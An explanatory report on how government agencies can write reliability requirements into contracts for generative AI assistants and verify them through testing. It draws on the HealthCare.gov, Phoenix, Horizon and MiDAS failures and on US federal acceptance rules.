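# How public agencies can specify and verify reliability when buying generative AI

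## What does an agency buy when it buys generative AI, and what would make it reliable?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. Public agencies use it to answer citizens' questions, draft documents and summarise records, and they often buy it from private firms. Tools that produce text rely on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text. The *Generative AI and Specialized Computing Infrastructure Acquisition Resource Guide* from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for the US federal government, describes how an LLM works. Training captures patterns in how words follow one another, and the model composes new sentences from those patterns instead of retrieving stored ones. It can therefore respond to questions nobody foresaw, but it can also state as fact something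 with no basis in any source, an error known as a fabrication or hallucination.

An agency that buys such software has to write into a contract how well it must perform, and then find out whether it does.

Suppose a benefits agency wants an assistant on its website to answer 100,000 questions a month from the public about who qualifies for food assistance. The likely questions are fairly well known. Participants in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of the US food-assistance programme SNAP, wanted to know which document to submit and how public health insurance might affect their food benefits. There is some evidence that such tools can help staff too. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers with factual questions, provided the chatbots were accurate.

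Many wrong answers do little harm. Someone who gets the wrong closing time for an office wastes a trip. But if the assistant wrongly tells a student that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply. This is a severe error, meaning a wrong output that could cause someone to lose money or rights, or could harm their health or safety. If 0.1% of the assistant's answers contain a severe error and each person asks one question, the assistant seriously misinforms 100 people a month, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of answers contain no severe error.

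### How a public purchase runs

A purchase starts with a requirement, a statement in the contract of what the vendor must deliver, which the agency can use to judge what it receives. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, divides the process into three phases. Before award, officials define requirements, plan the purchase and prepare the solicitation, the document that invites firms to make offers. At award, they evaluate the offers, negotiate prices and choose a firm. After award, they oversee the firm's performance, administer the contract and close it out. Close-out matters more for AI than for goods such as furniture because the agency has to settle what happens to its data and who keeps which rights.

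Acceptance, which comes after award, is the agency's formal acknowledgement that the delivery meets the contract. Once the agency accepts the delivery, its rights to reject it narrow. The benefits agency therefore needs a requirement that officials can apply at acceptance. "The assistant shall give accurate answers" is inadequate because it leaves open which questions count, who judges the answers and how many may be wrong. Sometimes there is no requirement at all. GAO reports that GSA once bought maintenance-tracking software to which the vendor had added a chatbot that nobody had specified.

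The kind of contract an agency signs also depends on how precisely it can describe its needs. A firm-fixed-price contract suits reasonably definite requirements. If neither side can yet price the work, the agency can use a cost-reimbursement contract and pay the vendor's allowable costs. Agencies can also order from the Federal Supply Schedule, a GSA catalogue of approved vendors with established prices. This is quicker than running a new competition, but the agency starts from terms that someone else negotiated.

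### The model, the system and the service

The public uses the benefits agency's model only through a system that also includes instructions, document search, filters and an interface. When an applicant asks a question, the search component looks for relevant passages in the agency's policy manual. The system sends the model those passages, the question and a set of standing instructions, such as to refer unclear cases to a caseworker. The model generates an answer, a filter checks it for forbidden content, and the interface displays it. Engineers call this combination of search and generation "retrieval-augmented generation", or RAG.

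Errors can enter at any of these steps. If the search returns last year's income limit, even an excellent model may repeat the wrong figure. If the instructions limit answers to two sentences, the model may leave out the exception that applies to the person asking. So a model's high score on a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is weak evidence of how well the agency's own assistant will work. The agency has to test the system it will use, with its own documents loaded.

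Whether the agency is buying a product or a service also matters. With a product, such as a copy of the software on the agency's own machines, the version that passed the acceptance test stays in place until the agency installs another. Most generative AI is instead sold as software as a service, which runs on someone else's computers and which the agency uses over the internet. The vendor can then replace the model without changing how the web page looks.

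GAO concludes that service contracts are often the better fit because AI needs continuing assessment, not just a check at delivery. It reasons partly that AI systems learn continuously from new data, which is truer of some systems than others. A typical LLM service changes when a firm updates the model, the instructions or the documents, not with each question it receives. GAO's conclusion still holds for such a service, because an acceptance test covers it only as it was on the day of the test.

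An agency can avoid some of this by running an open-weight model itself. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. The agency then controls when the model changes, but it needs more staff and computing power of its own and still has to keep the documents current.

### The firms behind the contract

In June 2026 GSA published a draft contract clause on LLMs that distinguished four roles in the supply chain. The law firm Crowell & Moring sets out the definitions in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Applied to the invented assistant, they look like this:

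| Role | What the firm does | What it can change in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Designs and trains the model, or makes it available | The model's behaviour, and how long a version remains on offer |
| Cloud host | Runs the model on its computers | Speed, capacity and outages |
| Integrator | Selects and configures the model for the task | Instructions, document search and filters |
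| Service provider | Delivers the finished application to the agency | The interface and user support |

One firm may fill several roles. The prime contractor is the firm that signs with the agency and answers for its subcontractors. It may be none of the first three. According to GSA's guide, developers sell directly and through resellers, cloud platforms and integrators. If the benefits agency signs with an integrator that also delivers the finished application, that firm can rewrite the instructions within a day but cannot retrain the model. It may learn of a change to the model at about the same time as the developer's other customers.

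Contracts deal with this through flow-down terms, which the prime contractor must also impose on its subcontractors. How far these terms can reach is disputed. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) pointed out that some AI providers have no contract with the government and may not even know that they are supporting a federal one. The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, objected that flow-down to developers of open-weight models is unworkable (PSC, 2026). Contractors have an interest in lighter duties, but the objection has merit because a developer that posts a model for free download may have no contract with anyone in the supply chain. However, that developer cannot alter a copy that the integrator has already downloaded, so the agency needs fewer promises from it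 about future changes.

GSA dropped the four definitions from the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause instead uses the term "subcontractors", which covers firms that supply goods or services in connection with the contract and handle government data. The four roles are still useful for working out who can repair what. Before signing, the benefits agency should ask the integrator what access it has to the model's developer, as GSA's guide also recommends. An integrator without that access can still promise that the whole assistant will meet a standard, but it would have to keep that promise by changing the parts it controls or switching models, and it will probably charge for the risk.

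### The parts of reliability

A single accuracy figure leaves out much of what an agency needs to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering to measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately from average success. Tests of 15 models on two benchmarks showed that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen faster. The paper tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software, and newer models have appeared since, so the gap may be a different size for a benefits assistant. An agency can still measure each property separately when it evaluates such an assistant.

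**Accuracy on the task** is the share of answers that are right for the agency's own users and questions. The failure rate is the share of outputs that count as wrong under the contract's definition. At a failure rate of 3%, the invented assistant gives 3,000 wrong answers a month, of which ten or a thousand could be severe. Rabanser and colleagues compute a separate safety score from how often a system breaks a set constraint and how bad the consequences are. They keep that score out of their overall average because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still average well. The agency has the same reason to limit severe errors separately from all errors.

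**Consistency** means getting the same result when asking the same thing twice. LLMs usually choose words with some randomness, so two applicants in identical circumstances can receive different answers. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share of successful runs, *p*, and score the task as (2*p* − 1)². A task that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A task that fails every time also scores 1, which is reasonable because testers can find and fix an error that always appears much more easily than one that comes and goes.

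Applicants also word the same question differently. One asks whether students are eligible for SNAP, another whether she can get food stamps while at college. The same researchers measure how well an assistant handles rewording by dividing its accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An assistant that answers 90% of the original questions correctly and 81% of the reworded ones scores 0.9.

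**Admitting uncertainty** means that the system signals when it is likely to be wrong. Its confidence should be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Confidence also needs to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones; otherwise the agency cannot choose a sensible cut-off below which questions go to a caseworker. The agency has to count referrals as well as mistakes, because an assistant could avoid factual errors by referring everyone to the telephone line, which would make it useless.

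**Availability** is the share of time during which people can use the system. It is the easiest part of reliability to measure and the most familiar, because ordinary software contracts already cover it. A promise of 99.5% availability over a 30-day month allows 3.6 hours of outage. Availability does not measure accuracy, so a system can meet this target while giving fabricated answers.

**Stability over time** matters because the contract lasts longer than any test. Drift is a change in performance after acceptance, caused by changes in the model, the documents or the users' questions. The benefits agency could see drift even if the vendor changes nothing. For example, if legislators alter a work requirement in spring, the assistant could start giving wrong answers about it in April after answering correctly in March.

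### Why failures are hard to count

The measured failure rate of a system that produces free text can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) graded a chatbot's answers to health questions in Nepali. It found 62.1% of responses accurate and 13.8% inaccurate, with about a quarter in neither group. Only 35.1% of conversations met every criterion, including relevance, adequacy, safety and suitable length. The failure rate was therefore about 14%, 38% or 65%, depending on whether a failure is an inaccurate answer, any answer not graded accurate, or any conversation that missed at least one criterion. A vendor and an agency could each report a correct failure rate from the same test and still differ widely.

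Even with a definition, graders (the people or models who decide whether an output is correct) may disagree on the right answer. In California's food-benefit system, a state manual turns federal and state requirements into detailed rules, counties apply them, and applicants can contest the result before a state hearings division (*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, 2025). The division's public register contains many cases in which an agency and a claimant disagreed about eligibility. If officials can lose such cases, graders can't assume that an official's reading of the manual is always correct.

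Grading also takes expertise. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians evaluated four chatbots' answers to 222 patient questions and judged between 21.6% and 43.2% of them problematic, depending on the chatbot. Those models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Agencies still need experts to grade answers, because a fluent answer can mislead in ways a lay reader would miss, and a senior caseworker can grade only a limited number in an hour.

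Severe errors are also hard to detect because they are rare. At the invented rate of 0.1%, a test of 100 questions has about a 90% chance of containing no severe errors. The agency cannot rely on complaints to find them later, either. The student who wrongly believes she does not qualify has no reason to complain, and the agency has no record of the application she did not make.

A test result also applies only to the version of the model, the instructions and the edition of the manual that were tested. If any of them changes, the result is at best an estimate. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist, so a buying agency cannot order a standard test after each change.

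The agency has to assemble its own test questions, and the mix matters as much as the number. In the Nepali study, four of the five topics with the most inaccurate answers were also among those with the most accurate answers, apparently because most questions concerned those topics. Suppose 90% of the benefits agency's questions are simple, with a failure rate of 1%, and 10% involve complicated households, with a failure rate of 20%. The overall failure rate is then 2.9%. A test split equally between simple and complicated questions would show 10.5%, and a test of only simple questions would show 1%. Federal guidance from 2025 tells agencies to test with data as close as possible to real use and to prevent the vendor from accessing that data.

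## Why did earlier government computer systems fail?

Agencies had trouble specifying and testing software long before generative AI. Four failures have left a detailed public record: the US health insurance website HealthCare.gov, Canada's Phoenix pay system, the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system and Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system. They involved four kinds of problem. Specification fails when the contract does not state clearly what the system must do. Testing fails when nobody establishes before launch whether the system does it. Disclosure fails when people who know of faults keep them from those who need to know. Management fails when officials have enough information to act but make bad decisions, or when nobody has clear authority to decide. Most of the cases involve more than one of these problems.

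### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov opened on 1 October 2013 so that people in 36 US states could compare and buy private health insurance. Outages, errors and slow pages kept many of them from using it. Two years earlier, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, had hired the firm CGI Federal to build the main system, which handled eligibility and enrolment. Another firm, QSSI, built a data hub that checked applicants' details against other government records.

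When CMS placed its order with CGI Federal, it did not know how many states would use the system or how many people would enrol, and it had not finished writing the regulations the system would have to apply, according to GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014). The statement of work asked for a system "sufficiently robust" to support the states' requirements at any point in its life, which gave neither side a way to judge whether the system was robust enough. CMS chose a cost-reimbursement contract with a fixed fee, which obliged it to pay even if the system was never finished. GAO thought this might have been reasonable given the uncertainty, but said it called for closer oversight. As CMS added and changed requirements, the money it had committed to the main system rose from $55.7 million to more than $209 million. In about 40 instances, CMS staff approved extra work without authority, at a cost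 of more than $30 million.

The contract required end-to-end tests, which check whether all the parts work together, and a readiness review before launch. CMS moved the review from March to September 2013 and then held only part of it. The end-to-end tests never took place, because the parts arrived too late. Even finished tests might not have shown whether the system worked. In a second review, published in March 2015, GAO found that none of the 14 test plans it examined for the main system had detailed criteria for passing or failing. Of 83 test cases written before launch, 58 lacked information on whether the system had passed.

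Technical staff at CMS knew that the project was in trouble. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the watchdog for CMS's parent department, interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors. It found that many staff avoided passing bad news to their superiors, largely because they believed they would succeed in the end and saw little use in causing alarm. A month before launch, CMS asked for a live demonstration, but CGI Federal showed snapshots of the software. The firm later gave two successful live demonstrations, and the leadership never seriously discussed a delay.

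The contract also required a surveillance plan, the agency's written plan for checking a contractor's performance, which could have helped CMS find faults earlier. Officials were not sure they had ever received one. Staff found a copy in June 2014, eight months after the launch, and told GAO they did not know of anyone using it to review the quality of the work.

Taxpayers bore nearly all of the financial loss. In August 2013 CMS sent CGI Federal a letter threatening to withhold part of its fee, then withdrew it a day later because the agency's chief operating officer preferred a different approach. CMS eventually declined to pay about $267,000, roughly 2% of the $12.5 million in fees that it paid the firm. The fee that CGI Federal could earn had risen with the cost of the work, from $3.4 million to $13.2 million. CMS then hired Accenture to continue the work for an estimated $91 million,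 and within five months had committed more than $175 million. CGI Federal denied that it had failed to meet the contract and blamed CMS's late requirements, and the vague statement of work gave it some basis for doing so.

### Phoenix

Canada's government hired IBM in 2011 to adapt commercial payroll software for 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, knew what it needed far more precisely than CMS did, and eventually listed 984 functions that pay staff would need at launch.

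The trouble started when the price exceeded the budget. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) recounts that IBM said in spring 2012 that the system would cost C$274 million, but the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that approves spending, had budgeted C$155 million three years earlier. Instead of asking for more money, the three executives running the project removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, which the government owes to employees such as those who fill in for a superior. They also cut the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two. In July 2013 they released IBM from any obligation to make the software accessible to employees with disabilities. When officials trim a contract in this way, a vendor can meet all its terms and still deliver a system that cannot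 pay people correctly.

The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions. Thirty were missing at launch. Of the other 81, 20% had failed the department's tests, and the department did not retest them. It never tested the system as a whole. Departments that helped with the final round of tests told the auditors that the criteria for passing were unclear. The remaining safeguard was a pilot in one department, which would have tried Phoenix in a real setting while the old system still issued the pay. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects and they could not reschedule it without delaying the launch.

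Many people outside the project knew about the faults. Fourteen departments and agencies reported significant concerns in January 2016. On 11 February the consulting firm Gartner, working for the Treasury Board's staff, warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system in parallel. The project also had its own outside review, but the project's executives approved the questionnaire and the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. On 18 February, six days before Phoenix went live, the executives told the deputy minister, the department's most senior civil servant, that everything was ready. They did not mention the serious problems they knew of, and he had no independent source of advice.

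In April 2016 about 30% of employees had errors in their pay, and a year later about 51% did. By the end of June 2017 the government still had more than C$520 million in overpayments and underpayments to correct. Officials had expected the wider pay reform to save C$70 million a year, but according to the Auditor General of Canada, Phoenix has instead cost the government hundreds of millions. These costs may become harder to track, because the Treasury Board has recommended an end to public reporting of them, according to the Public Service Alliance of Canada's *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix*. The alliance is a union with members to defend, but outsiders can also use public cost figures to judge whether a replacement is worth its price.

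### Horizon

The faults in HealthCare.gov and Phoenix were obvious soon after launch. Faults in Horizon, the Fujitsu system that kept the accounts of Post Office branches, caused harm for more than a decade because the Post Office treated the resulting shortfalls as theft by the system's users. Between 1999 and 2015, Horizon made money appear to be missing from branches, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of the subpostmasters who ran them, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people faced prosecution and only 50 to 60 escaped conviction.

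English courts helped the prosecutors by presuming that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. Subpostmasters rarely could, because they saw the figures on their own screens but not the records of faults elsewhere in the system. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* points out that Fujitsu prosecuted no one but controlled important technical evidence on which the prosecutions depended. A defendant therefore needed information from both the supplier and the organisation accusing her.

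The Post Office and Fujitsu both had reason to doubt Horizon's figures. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1* (Jones, 2025) quotes his finding that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless kept saying that its data was accurate. City AM reports that managers at Fujitsu also knew of the flaws.

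The first volume covers the human impact and compensation. Five more are still to come, and in July 2026 Sir Wyn said he expected to publish them together, after the people criticised in them have had a chance to respond. The inquiry has therefore not yet given its final view of Fujitsu's responsibility. Until it does, Horizon is strong evidence about the harm concealment can do, but much weaker evidence about which contract terms or tests would have prevented that harm.

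Subpostmasters lost savings and jobs because of the faults. Some were liable for small sums and others went to prison, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) notes that some died before receiving compensation. Redress payments had reached about £1.628 billion by late June 2026, according to government data that BTW Media cites. Fujitsu (2025) apologised when the first volume came out and said it was discussing a contribution with the government. Almost a year later, a committee of MPs was still urging the firm to make an interim payment "immediately".

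### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency also treated a computer's output as proof of wrongdoing, and it let the computer make the accusation. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024). From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency's new $52 million system, MiDAS, issued fraud findings against people who had claimed unemployment benefits.

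MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases in that period. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). That figure covers only the cases in the first review, and it measures the share of accusations that were false, not the share of all claims that MiDAS handled wrongly, although people often quote it as the system's error rate. A system that accused only 100 people out of a million could still be wrong about 93 of them. The agency later completed a review of 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. It reversed 85% of the accusations and began refunding $20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

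The state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the findings and that it had made matters worse by imposing large fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). Checking even a very small sample would have revealed the problem. If 85% of accusations are false, an official who examines ten at random should expect to find eight or nine false ones, and the chance of finding none is 0.15 to the power of ten, or less than one in 100 million. Agencies need large samples only when errors are rare. The first results of the state's review became public only in December 2016, more than three years after the accusations began.

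Claimants bore the loss, and few recovered much. The state seized pay and other assets from people it had accused. Claimants sued the agency in 2015, and after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could receive damages, the state agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024. The settlement covered only people whose assets the state first took on or after 9 March 2015. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, they numbered about 8,100, out of some 40,000 whom the system had accused without human supervision. The average payment was roughly $2,500 before lawyers' fees. The suit concerned the agency's treatment of claimants, so it did not settle whether the system met the terms of the state's purchase.

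### What carries over to generative AI

A requirement that an assistant be "accurate" has the same problem as "sufficiently robust", and the problem may be harder to solve for generative AI. CMS could list what HealthCare.gov had to do, and ended up with 3,779 functional requirements for the eligibility and enrolment part alone. The invented benefits agency cannot list every question that applicants will type, let alone every acceptable answer, so it has to define a failure rate over a sample of questions.

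That kind of requirement is easy to trim, and Phoenix shows how tempting that can be when the price is too high. In the earlier example, an official could lower the assistant's measured failure rate from 2.9% to 1% by dropping complicated households from the test, without improving any answers. If the agency intends to exclude those households, the assistant should refer them to a caseworker, and the agency should budget for the caseworkers.

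The reasons for end-to-end testing also apply to an LLM, but passing is weaker evidence of reliability than it is for payroll software. A function that calculates overtime correctly will normally keep doing so until somebody changes the code or the data. An LLM's answers to the same question can vary, so testers have to repeat questions. The parallel running that Gartner proposed for Phoenix also needs adapting, because there is no old assistant to compare with the new one. The agency could have caseworkers answer a sample of the same questions without seeing the assistant's replies, then examine the cases where the answers differ.

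Officials should be even more wary of demonstrations than CMS was. CGI Federal gave two good demonstrations of a website that broke down within weeks. A chatbot is easier to demonstrate well, because it answers fluently even when it is wrong and the presenter usually picks the questions.

Errors in an assistant's answers would also be harder to notice than a website that does not load, which makes the assistant more like Horizon. An applicant who says the assistant misled her will need a record of the conversation and of the version she used, and the vendor may hold both. If officials assume the assistant was right, she will struggle to show otherwise, as the subpostmasters did, though she might lose a few months of food benefits instead of her liberty.

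Some of this history is less relevant to buying a ready-made assistant. HealthCare.gov and Phoenix ran into trouble partly because contractors were building or heavily customising software against a deadline. A ready-made assistant works to some extent on the first day, so unfinished functions and runaway development costs are smaller risks. MiDAS is a close parallel only for systems that make decisions, and an assistant that explains the rules cannot fine anyone. The comparison becomes much closer if caseworkers start copying the assistant's answers into their decisions without checking them.

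### Was the contract really to blame?

Governments responded to failures like these partly by changing how they test and buy software. A serious objection is that bad management caused most of the harm, and better contract wording would not have prevented it.

Official reviews give this explanation considerable support. The HHS Office of Inspector General called the lack of clear leadership the most critical of the missteps behind HealthCare.gov. The Auditor General of Canada described Phoenix as "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". CMS already had contract terms requiring end-to-end tests and a surveillance plan, but did not use them. It later repaired HealthCare.gov without rewriting the original requirements, and with CGI Federal still in place. CMS brought staff and contractors together as one team, cut the list of priorities and added computing capacity.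 The site's availability rose from 43% to 93% during November 2013. Officials' decisions also mattered in Michigan and at the Post Office, where they chose to act against people based on a computer's output.

However, these reviews are less conclusive than they look, because auditors tend to find the kinds of causes they set out to examine. GAO studied the HealthCare.gov contracts and stressed undefined requirements and weak contract oversight. The inspector general studied how CMS managed the same project and gave the most weight to leadership. Canada's auditors examined the department's conduct, not IBM's. All four cases are also failures, and without comparable successes, nobody can say how often poor leadership or a vague contract leads to failure.

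A comparison within HealthCare.gov suggests that requirements matter in their own right. The data hub had the same agency, contract type and deadline as the main system, but CMS had built a prototype of the hub before ordering it and could give QSSI a clear technical framework. The hub generally worked as intended on launch day, although its cost still rose from $29.9 million to $84.5 million. Its paperwork was no better than the main system's. GAO sampled 67 of the hub's functional requirements and found that CMS had formally approved none of them. It seems to have helped that people understood what they were building. The hub was also simpler software, however, so this evidence is only suggestive.

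The contract also limited what good managers could have done. CMS officials told GAO that they could withhold only the part of the fee related to redoing defective work, and that they had trouble separating that rework from CGI Federal's other work. Even if they had withheld the entire fee, they would have kept $12.5 million on an order worth more than $209 million. A government can also go to court, as Indiana did in a long dispute with IBM over a welfare system, but litigation does not fix a faulty system.

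The objection is largely right about the immediate causes, and it is a good reason not to expect much from contract wording alone. An agency can always waive a term that its own managers find inconvenient, as CMS in effect did with its tests. Waiving a term quietly is harder if someone outside the project has to agree. The benefits agency could require the assistant to pass a defined test before launch, have the testers send their results directly to a senior official who does not run the project, and let only that official grant an exception, in writing. Under such a rule, Canada's deputy minister would have seen the failed tests before Phoenix went live, though he might still have approved the launch.

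## What did acceptance testing and modular contracting change?

Acceptance testing and modular contracting were agencies' main defences against bad software long before generative AI. In an acceptance test, an agency checks a delivery against the contract before losing most of its right to reject it. In modular contracting, an agency buys a system in small, separately usable pieces instead of under one large contract, so it commits less money before it sees something work. Both still help with LLMs, but acceptance testing needs more adapting.

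### An acceptance test, step by step

Suppose the benefits agency first buys an ordinary online calculator that tells applicants whether their income is low enough for food assistance. The contract requires the calculator to compare a household's monthly income with the limit for its size. Testers turn that requirement into test cases, each with an input and an expected result. If the limit for three people is $2,800, they try incomes just below, at and just above it, because programmers often make mistakes at such boundaries.

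| Case | Income entered | Expected result | Result in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,799 | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| 2 | $2,800 | Within the limit | Over the limit |
| 3 | $2,801 | Over the limit | Over the limit |

The testers also keep a traceability table, which links every requirement to its cases and so exposes any requirement that nobody has tested.

The vendor then freezes one version of the software for the duration of the test, so that it is clear which version passed. The two sides also agree on the test environment: the computers, data, connections and number of simultaneous users. A calculator that works for one tester may still fail when 10,000 applicants use it at once.

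In acceptance testing, the agency and vendor agree on the pass criteria before anyone sees a result. For example, they might require that every eligibility case pass and that no more than five cosmetic faults remain. This protects the vendor from new demands and makes it harder for officials to reinterpret a bad result when the launch date is close.

Testers record each failure in a defect list, with its severity and the steps that reproduce it. They list case 2 as severe because the calculator marks eligible people as ineligible. The vendor finds that a programmer wrote "below the limit" instead of "at or below the limit" and delivers version 2.4. The testers repeat case 2 and then all the other cases, in case the repair broke something else. An authorised official accepts the new version if it meets the criteria, and otherwise rejects it or accepts it on conditions.

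### The US rules on inspection and acceptance

Most US federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). A state benefits agency follows its own state's purchasing law, but it can borrow the federal procedure.

The government is rewriting the FAR, so officials have to check which text applies to them. In 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, published new model text for each part. Agencies put this text into force without formal rulemaking by issuing class deviations, which are approved departures from the regulation for a whole class of contracts. At the Department of Commerce (2025), for example, the new definitions took effect on 15 January 2026. Virtually all federal agencies have adopted such deviations, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). By late September 2026 the council had issued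 eight of the 12 proposed rules that will make the changes permanent, with no date for final versions. None of the eight covered Part 46, which deals with quality assurance. To find the rules on acceptance, officials therefore need their agency's deviation as well as the codified FAR, which still had the older wording in March 2026.

The Department of Energy's *Part 46* (2025) reproduces the model text. Under that text, officials should reject anything that does not conform to the contract in all respects. They ordinarily give the vendor a chance to correct it first, within the delivery schedule and usually at no extra cost. If faults remain, the next step depends on how serious they are. A critical fault is likely to create hazardous conditions or prevent a vital agency mission, and a major fault is likely to make the product fail or become much less usable. All other faults are minor.

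Officials ordinarily have to reject a delivery with a critical or major fault, but they may accept it for reasons such as urgency. They first need technical advice that it is safe and will do its job, and the office responsible for the technical requirements must agree. They must also obtain a lower price or something else of value. Under conditional acceptance, the vendor has to correct the faults by a set date, and officials generally withhold enough money to cover the work. These safeguards are weaker if the office giving the technical advice also wants to launch the system.

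The fault definitions also fit a benefits assistant poorly. A wrong answer that causes a family to lose three months of food assistance is neither clearly hazardous nor enough to stop the agency's mission. The contract should therefore state which failures count as critical, such as a rate of severe errors above a set limit.

Officials have to send a rejection promptly, with reasons, because silence legally counts as acceptance in some cases. If the benefits agency puts the assistant on its public website while caseworkers are still grading the test answers, the vendor could argue that the agency has already accepted it.

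### Lighter rules for commercial products

Many AI assistants are sold commercially, and GAO notes that recent FAR changes generally require agencies to buy commercial products and services when possible. For a commercial service, the model text requires the government to rely on the vendor for all testing before the vendor offers the service for acceptance. A similar rule covers commercial products, unless buyers in that market customarily inspect them during production.

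The agency can still run its own test. The same text requires government quality assurance before acceptance and forbids contracts that prevent the government from inspecting. The most natural reading is that the agency should stay out of the vendor's development process but may test the finished assistant.

The agency should use that right, because no other customer has used an assistant loaded with the agency's policy manual and instructions. Relying on the vendor makes sense for a laptop that thousands of other customers already use.

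The standard clause for commercial purchases, numbered 52.212-4 in the codified FAR, also lets the government test what the vendor offers and require repairs or replacement. After acceptance, the government must act within a reasonable time after it discovered, or should have discovered, the defect, and before any substantial change in the item's condition, unless the defect caused the change. This second condition suits physical goods better than hosted models, because a vendor that updates its model every month could argue that the item has changed. The contract should rule that argument out. The September 2026 proposals include Part 12, on commercial buying, so officials should check the clause's wording in their own solicitation.

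Under the codified FAR, an agency that orders from GSA's Federal Supply Schedule may inspect all services, and it carries out the tests specified in the order's surveillance plan. If the plan covers only availability, officials will have a weaker basis for testing the AI's answers.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. A new contract would have made FEMA miss key deadlines, so it used an existing one, whose terms did not let it require the vendor to test the tool after award. FEMA has since retired the tool, though GAO does not link that decision to the missing tests.

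The overhaul also removed a general list of vendors' duties, as the law firm Schwabe's *Part 46* (2025) shows by comparing the old and new texts. Under the old list, a vendor had to control quality, offer only work that met the contract, make sure its suppliers had acceptable quality control, and keep evidence when the contract required it. Some of these duties survive in individual clauses, such as the FAR's *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price*, which requires the vendor to keep records of its inspections and show them to the government. But commercial purchases normally use the commercial clause instead, so an agency that wants to see the vendor's test records should ask for them in the contract.

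### Defects hidden at acceptance

Under the inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is final except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or anything else the contract provides. A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but would not have been found by a reasonable inspection. The government can make the vendor correct such a defect or refund part of the price.

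How much this helps the benefits agency depends on the error. Suppose the assistant was already telling all students that they were ineligible when the agency accepted it. Many students ask about food assistance, so a reasonable test would have included them, and the vendor could argue that the agency accepted the defect. The agency would have a better claim if the error affected only students who had recently left foster care and worked irregular hours. Testing less would not preserve the agency's rights, because the standard is what a reasonable inspection would have found.

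An error that first appears after a model update in the fourth month is not a latent defect, because it did not exist at acceptance. The agency needs a separate term requiring the assistant to meet the standard throughout the contract.

A breach is also harder to prove, because a single wrong answer is not enough if the contract allows 3% of answers to be wrong. The agency would have to show, perhaps months after the vendor withdrew that version of the model, that the failure rate already exceeded 3% at acceptance. So it should keep the test questions, the answers and a record of the exact configuration it accepted.

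### Independent verification

An agency can also hire a third party to test the system. Engineers call this independent verification and validation. Verification checks whether the system matches its specification, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 describes three kinds of independence: the testers choose their own methods, report to someone outside the project, and have a budget that the project's managers do not control.

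The model FAR text leaves room for outside testers, because government quality assurance may take place "under the direction of" government personnel. The Army, for example, bought test and evaluation services as part of Project Linchpin, its programme to build shared AI infrastructure. A funding body can sometimes require outside testers. The US Department of Health and Human Services may require independent verification when a state computer project it helps fund misses deadlines or milestones, and the verifier must normally be independent of both the state and the vendor.

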